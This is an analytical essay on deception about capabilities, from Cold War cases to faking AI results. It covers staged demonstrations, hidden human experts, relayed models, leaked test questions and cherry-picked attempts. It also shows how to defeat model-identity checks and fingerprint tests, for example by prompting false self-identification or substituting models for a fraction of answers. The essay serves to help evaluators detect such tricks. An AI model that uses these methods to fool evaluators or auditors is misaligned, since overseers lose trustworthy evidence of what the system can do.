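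The hidden plan made a genuine success harder to believe. Suppose a good interceptor hits its target 60% of the time and a poor one 10%. An observed hit is then six times as likely to come from the good one. If explosives can turn half of all misses into apparent hits, the good interceptor seems to succeed 80% of the time and the poor one 55%. An apparent hit is then only about 1.5 times as likely to come from the good one. An audience that learns about the explosives would have to apply the lower ratio to any test that might have used them. Pryor warned Aspin that public confidence in the department's test results could disappear.

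Nobody has shown that the plan changed Soviet behaviour. The officials quoted in 1993 claimed that the wider deception helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reported that the Russian politician Vladimir Lukin had told him, "You accelerated our catastrophe by about five years." But Lukin was answering a question about American security policy and SDI in general, so his remark is little evidence of the effect of false information. The staged explosion cannot have contributed, because the interceptors never came close enough to make it convincing. Weinberger said that the Soviets could read most of the American data. If he was right, a fake would have had to convince engineers studying the flight as well as politicians watching the film.

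Even the genuine hit was poor evidence that the United States could defend itself. The project's successor hit its target in the first of four attempts and then failed three times, and the Congressional Research Service counts about seven successes in about eighteen attempts against long-range missiles from the early 1980s to 2006. Officials also exaggerated later results without any known plan to deceive a rival. In *Strategic Defense Initiative*, GAO examined seven later tests, five of which the SDI office had called successes, and concluded that the office had inaccurately described some results from four of the seven.

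The 1993 allegations show how a deception aimed at a foreign rival can also reach people at home. According to the four officials, false information meant for Moscow ended up in closed briefings to Congress and helped justify more spending. GAO found no evidence that the department had deceived Congress about whether the technology was feasible, but Congress still paid for the tests without knowing about the plan. A government that tells legislators about a deception increases the number of people who can reveal it, but if it doesn't tell them, they may base their own decisions on a forgery.

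### Operation Shocker

Operation Shocker depended on a rival's trust in one man, rather than on a single event that outsiders could watch, as in the missile plan. In 1959, the FBI arranged for a Soviet naval attaché to meet Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant who pretended to be a greedy traitor for the next 21 years. The journalist David Wise told the story in *Cassidy's Run* (2000), drawing on secret documents and interviews in both countries. Wise told C-SPAN that Cassidy was an ordinary man who had dropped out of high school and had no training as a spy.

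The FBI watched who contacted Cassidy in order to identify Soviet spies, and the Defense Department used him to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. He passed on a mixture of genuine and false material about nerve gas that was meant to sidetrack the Soviet chemical weapons programme, according to Publishers Weekly's *Cassidy's Run*. The operation exposed ten spies, and two FBI agents died during it.

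According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Cassidy's Run*, the Soviet Union paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for more than 4,500 pages of classified documents. That is an average of about four pages a week for 21 years. Cassidy began with information about a nuclear power plant at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and moved on to nerve gas later (Kirkus Reviews, 2000). His Soviet contacts therefore had time to check his earlier material before they received the nerve gas formulas.

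Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak intelligence officer, described the same method. In a passage that *Soviet Strategic Deception 1955-1981* quotes, he argues that a deceiver can win the victim's confidence only by supplying a considerable amount of plausible information that the victim can verify. The deceiver then adds the false material. Bittman's example is an operation that the Czechoslovak general staff began in 1963 to mislead NATO about the strength of the Czechoslovak army.

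Most private forgers could not follow this advice in military matters because they have no real secrets to give away. A government has them, but using them as bait also helps its opponent. Some of the documents that Cassidy handed over were accurate, and even a formula that American chemists considered useless could have given Soviet chemists an idea. According to the publisher's summary, the operation "could have spurred" the Soviet Union to create the world's most powerful nerve gas.

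That claim is much less certain than the story of the operation itself. Kirkus Reviews found Wise weaker on the operation's importance in the wider Cold War. The Soviet payments are good evidence that Cassidy's handlers trusted him, but they do not show that chemists in Moscow believed a particular formula. The chemists could test it in a laboratory, and nerve gas was only part of Cassidy's work, so the handlers might have kept paying for his other documents even if the formula failed. To show that the deception led to a new weapon, a historian would need evidence that Soviet chemists followed the false lead and would not otherwise have done the work.

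### The invented biological weapons programme

American intelligence also fed the Soviet Union false information about a secret biological weapons programme. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons and ended the American offensive programme, but Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the FBI and CIA, passed on the claim that the work was continuing in secret. Other sources gave the Soviets the same story. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, described the operation a quarter of a century later in a magazine article, *Polyakov's Run* (2000), and asked whether the American deceivers had been "a little too clever".

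The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but its leadership intensified work on them in January 1973, around the time it received the false reports. If Soviet leaders believed that the United States was cheating, they had a reason to cheat too, and officials who wanted a larger programme had an argument against anyone who preferred to obey the treaty. Even if the deception was meant to make the Soviet Union waste money, it may have helped create a real threat to the United States.

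Garthoff also seems to have suspected that Operation Shocker had a similar effect. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a newsletter's account of a 2001 conference at Princeton, where Garthoff said a double agent operation might have spurred the Soviets to produce more lethal chemical and biological agents. The newsletter identifies the operation as Cassidy's. This is a second-hand report of a cautious remark, so it adds little to the evidence from timing.

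The timing suggests that the false reports had an effect, but Soviet leaders also had other reasons to expand the programme. Their country had been studying biological weapons since the 1920s, and scientists were just beginning to develop genetic engineering, which promised new kinds of weapon. The expansion might have happened without any American encouragement. The false reports plausibly strengthened the case for a decision that Soviet leaders already found attractive, but the evidence does not show that they caused the programme.

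Polyakov gave the story credibility that a forged document could not, because he was a Soviet general and his superiors heard it from a colleague instead of a foreigner whose motives they would question. A government usually needs years of intelligence work to gain a source like this. Using him to spread false information risks exposing him, because anyone who discovers the lie may start asking where it came from.

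### The missile gap and other mistakes without a forger

A government may believe in a foreign capability that does not exist even if nobody has forged evidence of it. In the late 1950s, many American experts thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and might use its lead to blackmail the United States or attack first. They pressed for a rapid American build-up to close this "missile gap". In 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes these figures from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser.

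The Bulletin's article treats the missile gap as the Americans' own mistake. The Army and Navy had disagreed with the alarming estimates, but their views were sidelined, and the government kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. This secrecy protected intelligence sources, but it also prevented outsiders who might have challenged the gap from seeing the evidence against it.

The same article gives an earlier example. Many scientists began work on the American atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Hitler had decided against a full-scale effort by June 1942, because his advisers thought it would take too long to affect the war. According to the article, the scientists were still right to act on the little information they had. Germany caused this response without faking a bomb project, because it had capable physicists and its enemies could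 not see their work.

A 1989 CIA review, which Ramsay also describes, found that every major American intelligence assessment from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overestimated Soviet plans to modernise and expand the nuclear arsenal. The analysts had used the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later years, but the Soviet Union never built missiles at that rate again. But Melvin Goodman, a former senior CIA analyst, thought the review supported the view that officials had deliberately inflated the threat to justify American military spending.

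These mistakes make it difficult to measure how well any deception worked. Suppose analysts overestimate a rival 40% of the time when they see no forged evidence and 50% of the time when they do. Among those who see the forgery and overestimate the rival, four in five would have done so anyway. A forger who counted all of them as successes would think the forgery five times as effective as it was. Officials who ran a deception have an incentive to make that error, and so do journalists who want a dramatic story.

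A forger can still exploit an audience's habits. Analysts who expect past growth to continue are likely to accept a false report that fits the trend, and may see little need to check it. The forger then supplies only a small part of the evidence for their mistaken conclusion. The forgery is also harder to discover, because removing it would barely change that conclusion.

### How long insiders can keep the secret

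A larger organisation can produce more convincing evidence, but more people then know that the evidence is false. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a mathematical model of this problem. He developed it to test popular conspiracy theories and estimated its parameters from known scandals. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of revealing it in a year, the probability that it comes out within t years is:

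L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the probability that nobody reveals the secret in a given year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the probability that at least one person does. The exponential adds up this risk over time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes assumes that one leak, whether accidental or from a whistle-blower, is enough to expose the conspiracy, and that the risk in any year does not depend on how long the secret has lasted. This version of the model keeps N constant, which suits a deception that people must actively maintain.

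Suppose that each person has a 4 in a million chance of revealing the secret each year. The first two columns of results below follow from the formula. The last adds a 5% chance each year that a rival's spies discover the deception by themselves:

| People who know | Exposed within 5 years | Exposed within 20 years | Exposed within 5 years, with spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 23% |
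| 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 97% | 69% |

The results for large groups are sensitive to p. If each person were ten times as likely to talk, 1,000 people would have an 18% chance of exposure within five years instead of 2%. Grimes estimated the rate from only a few scandals, all of which had come to light. The sample omits conspiracies that were never discovered, so the model may overestimate how often people talk.

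Leaving out espionage has the opposite effect. Grimes designed the model for secrets that insiders keep from the public, but a government that fakes a military capability is trying to deceive an opponent that has its own intelligence service. That service may recruit an insider or break into a computer without anyone deciding to blow the whistle. In the table, this risk matters far more than leaks when only 50 people know. It could also determine whether a deception is worth attempting. In the earlier example of the faking threshold, a government gained only if the chance of exposure was below 20%. A secret shared by 1,000 people meets that condition if leaks are the only risk, but not if the government also faces spies.

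The people who know a secret may also be far fewer than those who work on the project. John Pike, a prominent critic of SDI, suggested in 1993 that a small core of engineers could have put beacons on the missiles with few others knowing. GAO later rejected the claim that a beacon had guided the interceptor, but Pike's general point is sound, because technicians can build a test range and launch a real missile without learning that an explosion was faked.

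The Soviet biological weapons programme was a much larger secret. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them under the cover of civilian ministries and a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The West learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. One of them, Ken Alibek, had worked in Biopreparat for 17 years and claims in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its activities.

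If 50,000 people had known the programme's true purpose from 1973, its chance of lasting until 1989 without a leak would be only about 6% under the model. If only 5,000 had known, the chance would be 73%. The programme's secrecy is therefore less surprising if most workers saw only their own part of it. The Soviet Union also restricted travel and punished disclosure severely, both of which would lower p. The model treats each year as equally risky, but Alibek left only after the Soviet state had collapsed, when its threats and rewards were much weaker.

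A leak can also be inaccurate. The four officials who spoke in 1993 revealed a real deception plan, but much of what they said about the fourth test was probably wrong. Their disclosure also came too late to help the plan's target, the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

### What carries over to AI

Missy Cummings, an AI expert quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that other countries might waste large sums trying to copy them. Her point applies better to a government with a real laboratory and credible scientists than to a private company that must keep investors convinced for years. The Soviet Union could potentially track an interceptor with its own instruments, but an AI system runs inside a computer, so a rival may have nothing to observe except the result that the system's owner releases.

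A false research lead may be easier to expose in AI than in chemical weapons. If a double agent supplies a fake training method, the rival can test it on a small model. Researchers constantly test honest ideas this way, and most do not lead to a breakthrough, so one more failure would do little harm. The deceiver would do better to claim that the method works only at a scale few can afford to test, but the rival might refuse to pay for such a test before seeing signs of progress in smaller experiments.

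Genuine bait may also harm the deceiver more when it is AI software than when it is a chemical formula. Soviet chemists who received a real formula still had to make the substance and turn it into a weapon. A rival that receives working software can copy it immediately and use it in many projects. In countries where private companies build the most capable models, the government may not own the secrets it wants to give away. It would then have to persuade a company to help a foreign competitor, or take the material and involve more people in the deception.

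Those companies also have less control over their staff than the Soviet state had over its scientists. Researchers change jobs, start rival companies and work with people from other countries. Those who leave a secret project still know about it, so N grows as replacements join. Suppose 1,000 people work on a faked AI project, and a fifth of them leave and are replaced each year. After five years, 2,000 people know the secret. With the original value of p, this turnover raises the chance of a leak only from 2% to 3%. But if people in this more open profession are also ten times as likely to talk, the chance reaches about 25%.

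A government could reduce the risk by moving the work to a closed military laboratory and binding its staff with secrecy laws. That would bring conditions closer to those of Biopreparat, but well-known researchers would have to leave their companies and stop attending conferences. A rival could notice their absence without learning what they were doing. Their absence would also make a false story about a secret project more believable, so a government might recruit a few famous scientists partly to support such a story.

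Public AI products give a rival another way to check a claim. A foreign government can use a company's released models to estimate how quickly they are improving. If another state announces a secret system far ahead of them all, analysts can ask how it overcame problems that every public developer still faces. Public products are much less useful for detecting understated capabilities, because a company can sell one model while its government keeps a stronger one.

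## Staged demonstrations and false test scores

In most AI demonstrations, the audience sees only the questions and the answers, and has to trust the presenter about what happens in between. The answers could come from people in another room or from another developer's model. The presenter may have known the questions for months. Even if the system does the work itself, the presenter may be showing its best attempt out of a thousand, or hiding how much compute each answer took.

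With any of these tricks, a fake cannot outperform the combined people, models and prepared answers behind it, but it can outperform any one of them. If three experts each solve half of a set of problems, and their successes are independent, together they will solve 87.5% of the set. A forger who can tell which answers are right could therefore present a system that seems better than any of the three. Checking answers is easy when each is a program that either runs or crashes, but checking a long proof may take another expert.

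### Hidden people

People can solve many of the problems that developers use to test AI, often for very little money. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve every game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game before bonuses.

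Ordinary players would still have trouble imitating the best AI systems, because ARC Prize also counts moves. GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person who completed that level. A forger would have to find unusually good players or let them practise first.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the company said the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or outside help. The former medallists who graded the answers could not tell from them whether OpenAI had followed those conditions. Scientific American noted that 26 of the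 630 students scored higher than the model. A few gifted teenagers could therefore have produced the same score, though there is no sign that OpenAI used hidden contestants.

To fake scores on harder problems, a forger needs people with rarer skills. Suppose an inspector brings 200 new problems that would each take an expert eight hours, or 1,600 hours in total. If the answers are due in 24 hours and each expert works for 12 hours, the forger needs about 134 experts. Each could solve one problem alone, and pairs could then use their remaining four hours each to solve the other 66. At $200 an hour, the work would cost $320,000.

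Most governments could afford that, and many already employ suitable scientists in their laboratories and can bind them with secrecy laws. A private company would find it harder to recruit 134 experts secretly. Experts who use AI would also need less time. If a public model cut the work on each problem from eight hours to two, 34 people would be enough.

A short deadline is much harder to meet. If the inspector hands over all 200 problems at once and wants the answers within 30 minutes, the forger needs at least 3,200 experts, even if they can divide each problem perfectly. Real problems usually have some steps that must follow one another, and extra people cannot speed those up:

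| Part of each problem that experts cannot divide | Experts per problem | Experts for 200 problems at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 3,200 |
| 15 minutes | 31 | 6,200 |
| 25 minutes | 91 | 18,200 |
| More than 30 minutes | No number is enough | No number is enough |

An AI developer with enough chips can run many copies of a model at once, so a large batch of questions with a short deadline separates a real system from a hidden workforce. But some real systems are slow. If a developer truthfully says that its model needs three hours for a hard problem, the model would fail a test with a 30-minute limit. The inspector could instead allow three hours and send more problems.

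A little human help is harder to detect than a full team of hidden experts. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's models worked alongside human experts for a week. OpenAI described the supervision as limited, but its researchers sometimes asked the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports.

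Asking a model to "clarify step three" supplies no mathematics but may reveal that step three is wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company's method "leaves a lot to be desired". A government that wanted to cheat could give such hints deliberately. The model would still write every line, and a transcript might not reveal the cheating unless it included all the failed attempts and the instructions that followed them.

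### Another developer's model

A forger can avoid most of the problems of using hidden people, at little cost, by passing each question to another developer's model and presenting the reply as its own model's. ARC Prize's highest-scoring run of Astra cost about $19,000, so anyone who could secretly relay the same games to Astra could have bought a nearly perfect result for roughly that price.

The trick works well for a country that wants to seem level with the leaders but badly for one that wants to seem ahead of them. A relayed system will do no better than the model behind it, and a rival can put the same questions to every public model. But a government with a stolen or privately supplied copy of a stronger, unreleased model could show results that no public system could match. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI described an internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6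 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

A forger that ran a stolen copy of a model's weights on its own machines would also be harder to expose. If a system relies on another company's servers, inspectors can stop it by disconnecting the demonstration from outside networks, and the company may notice the inspectors' unusual questions in its records. Neither of these easy checks works on a stolen copy, so inspectors would have to look for statistical traces of the original model in the answers.

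Whether a government built its AI model or got it elsewhere may not matter much to a rival concerned mainly with what that government could do next month. It matters more over several years, because a supplier can cut off access, and a government that stole a model may not be able to build the next version.

### Questions known in advance

Hidden experts face no time pressure if they get the questions in advance. If someone leaks the inspector's 200 problems 100 working days before the test, two experts working eight-hour days could solve them all. The system then only has to look up the stored answers, which takes seconds. A government could obtain the questions by running the test itself or by spying on the organisation that writes them.

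In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a dispute over the results of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a benchmark of "new and unpublished" mathematics problems. Test writers keep problems unpublished so that a model cannot learn the answers from the internet during training. This doesn't help if the developer gets the problems some other way, so an audience also needs to know who had access to them.

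A leak can produce a perfect score, but only on the leaked questions. A system that can solve 40% of a certain kind of problem, and has stored answers to half of a 200-question test, will get all 100 leaked questions right and about 40 of the others, for a score of about 70%. If an inspector then writes 50 similar questions, the system will answer about 20 correctly, while a system that could really solve 70% would answer about 35. The stronger system would get 20 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tests.

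Test questions may also have published answers that the examiner doesn't know about. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found answers in existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake.

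Bloom could correct the claim quickly because the papers were public. If a government presented its own scientists' secret result as an AI discovery, outsiders would find no earlier paper. But this would work only for problems its scientists had already solved, so the government would have to choose the problem itself, which should make a careful audience suspicious.

### Selected successes

A presenter can also mislead an audience by running a real system many times and showing only the best result. If a system has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A film of one success would be genuine, but it would make an unreliable system look dependable. The forger has to pay for all 50 attempts and be able to recognise a success. A government can use secrecy laws to hide the failed attempts.

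An inspector can expose this by choosing the tasks and allowing one attempt at each. The system should complete about one of 20 tasks of the same difficulty. If it were as reliable as it looked in the film, it would complete about 18.

A success picked from many attempts still shows what the system can do, and sometimes that is enough to make it dangerous. A system that breaks into a network on one attempt in 50 is a serious threat if the other 49 go unnoticed. Showing only the successes therefore misleads a buyer who needs reliable software much more than it misleads a rival who fears one successful attack.

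Developers can choose which problems to report, as well as which attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that it said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Solving ten of 12 problems would suggest a much more capable system than solving ten of 1,000.

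OpenAI gave more information in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The ratio of groups to problems, about 9%, is not a success rate, because one group can contain several results and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the company published the results it considered significant enough.

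Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of its own questions, because they were too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of. If so, even a full list of failures would be hard to interpret, because a model that picks its own problems may favour those it can solve.

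### Hidden computing costs

A real result can also mislead people about how easily the developer could repeat it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all of the October manuscripts came from one AI agent responding to one prompt, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If a government spent millions on one answer and described it as an afternoon's work, the answer would still show what its system could do, but people would overestimate how often the system could do it.

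Governments are well placed for this kind of deception because they can reserve a whole national computing centre for one demonstration. They cannot show more than their system can do with all that hardware, but a rival may wrongly assume that they can run thousands of similar projects at once. An inspector could not detect the extra compute by setting a deadline, since many chips can work in parallel, and would have to measure the hardware or supply it.

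Vague descriptions can cause the same confusion without any intention to deceive. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) needed to find the ten solutions from August would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison took the figure to mean $2,000 for each problem, or ten times as much. Neither reading includes the cost of failed attempts on other problems.

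### Two honest scores for one model

Even without any of these tricks, a developer can choose from a wide range of honest scores. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

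| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed its conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

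Astra's best score on the Standard harness, 62.7%, is the better figure for comparing it with its competitors, because that harness treats every developer's model alike. The Provider Adapter lets Astra use features that OpenAI designed for it, so its best score there, 99.9%, is a better indication of what the complete system can do. ARC Prize does not consider either score proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

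News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. The comparison made Astra's score look nearly 13 times as high as Sol's, when it was about eight times as high on the same harness.

A government could use the same choice to deceive a rival in either direction. It could report 99.9% to seem strong or 17.5% to seem weak. Anyone who repeated the test with the settings used for the low score would probably get a similar result. The government could easily defend that score by saying that it had used a standard test and a low setting to save money.

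Even independent testers cannot see part of the system. ARC Prize ran the games itself, but it cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves between requests. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI misused this, but a government that offered a similar service could have another model, or even a person, produce the responses.

### What a difficult proof shows

An audience can check some results without trusting the developer. OpenAI provided versions of many of its October manuscripts in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If the check succeeds, the statement written in Lean follows from the assumptions. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

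Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problem in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs without Lean versions might contain serious errors.

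A successful Lean check does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof of it, and asked Astra to translate the proof into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its translation, and Lean accepted the result.

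They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time. For instance, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest version in Lean requires five and therefore proves less. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is a good reason to distrust the paper, but only a weak reason to doubt that OpenAI has a valid proof.

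A true Lean statement can also come with an exaggerated description. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics. Five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while they checked it. According to a critical blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, they released it the following month with assessments that mainly confirmed that the Lean code matched the written claims.

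The post accuses OpenAI of describing some of the accompanying material as a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, although the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. Its author plainly dislikes OpenAI's approach, but others can check the objection now that the material is public after a month of secrecy.

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not whether a person or a machine wrote it. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent about $15 million worth of computing power to find a solution. OpenAI denied this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Settling the dispute would require records of what the mathematicians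 wrote, what OpenAI's staff read and its models were given, and when.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind each result. OpenAI published the average compute but not the prompts or the model's name. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says the claim that one agent solved each problem from one prompt should be treated as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

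The number of results is better evidence of their origin than any single proof. A hidden mathematician could have solved one famous problem, but producing the whole collection would have required a hidden team to solve hundreds of open problems in many fields without publishing any of them. If most of the Lean-checked results prove to be new as well as correct, a hidden team becomes a very unlikely explanation. In that case, people may still have given hints or chosen the questions, but a powerful AI system must have done much of the work.

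A government that published a similar collection could convince a rival that it had access to such a system. Proving that it had built the system would be harder, because a stolen copy of another developer's model could have produced the same proofs.

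## Faking which AI system or developer is responsible

A government that passes off a stolen or borrowed model as its own has to hide where the model came from for as long as the claim matters. A government that wants to frame a rival has to make the rival's model or staff seem responsible for something they did not do. Investigators have five main ways to work out which model produced a text or carried out an attack, and a forger can interfere with all of them to some degree:

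| Evidence | What investigators examine | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | The model's answer when someone asks for its name or maker | Anyone who trains the model or writes its instructions |
| Fingerprint | Statistical habits in the model's writing | Whoever runs the service, by mixing models or imitating a style |
| Watermark | A hidden pattern that a developer adds to its model's text | Anyone who can learn the pattern by using the model |
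| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Whoever holds the file, by altering it, or an accuser who prepares a false match |
| Access records | Logs of accounts, payments and requests | The company that keeps them, or customers who give false details |

A government that runs an AI service controls almost everything its customers see, but not a foreign developer's access records or the conversations customers saved.

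### Asking a model for its name

Developers usually train a chatbot to give its name and maker, so the obvious way to identify one is to ask it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* by asking four openly available models about their identity, 500 times for each version. The answers gave the model's family and developer, but were correct about details such as size less than 5% of the time.

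The researchers then gave three of the models a hidden instruction that they were LLaMA, a model made by Meta. The models answered correctly much less often, although one occasionally replied that it came from Mistral AI, not Meta.

A model may also give the wrong name without being told to. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. One possible reason is that developers train models on internet text, which includes a lot of ChatGPT's output. When Tian added the kind of instruction a dishonest reseller might use, every substitute model gave the name of the model it had replaced.

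If an honest service gives the expected name 95% of the time, and a dishonest one has instructed its model to do the same, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't help distinguish them. An unexpected name is more informative, because few companies want their chatbot to identify itself as a competitor's product. But it may only reflect the text the developer used for training.

### Fingerprints in a model's writing

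Models differ in the words they use most, the length of their answers and their use of headings and lists. A program trained on thousands of examples can learn these differences and guess which model wrote a new text. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier researchers could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger and smaller versions of the same model about 80% of the time.

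Cai and colleagues examined how well such tests work when the company running the model is trying to cheat. They began with a common way to save money, storing the model's weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. They trained programs to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, using 10,000 examples of each version. The programs were right between 48% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores did not help much either. One Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

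Another test compares a large sample of a service's answers with answers from the genuine model and calculates whether chance could explain the difference. A provider can weaken this test by substituting another model for only some of the answers. When compressed models supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is the same as its false alarm rate for an honest provider. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

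Honest providers can fail these checks too. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, using settings that should make a model repeat itself exactly. The answers never matched word for word, probably because of differences in hardware and software. They conclude that no software-only method can reliably catch a determined cheat. They have more confidence in secure hardware that attests which model is running, though the provider has to agree to use it.

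These failures matter more to a customer than to an intelligence analyst who wants to know who built a model. Compressing a model doesn't change who built it, so the analyst doesn't need to detect the compression. The 98% figure is more relevant to the analyst, but it comes from models that nobody had disguised.

### Substitution in unofficial services

Resellers already replace one model with another, apparently for profit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow" APIs, which sell access to well-known models without the developer's permission, often in countries where the developer does not offer its service. The study found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Some of those papers may therefore attribute their results to the wrong model.

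The researchers tested three popular services in depth, each of which claimed to offer the same eight models. For each of the 24 combinations of service and model, they sent questions chosen to bring out differences between models, then compared the answers with a database of known fingerprints. Eleven combinations matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right model but differed from the official version more than expected. Two services that claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

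Models also often performed worse through unofficial APIs. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on questions from the American medical licensing exam through its official API, but about 37% through the three unofficial ones. Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 percentage points lower on a mathematics competition through one unofficial service than through the official API. Another service's science and mathematics scores were, on average, within about three points of the official ones.

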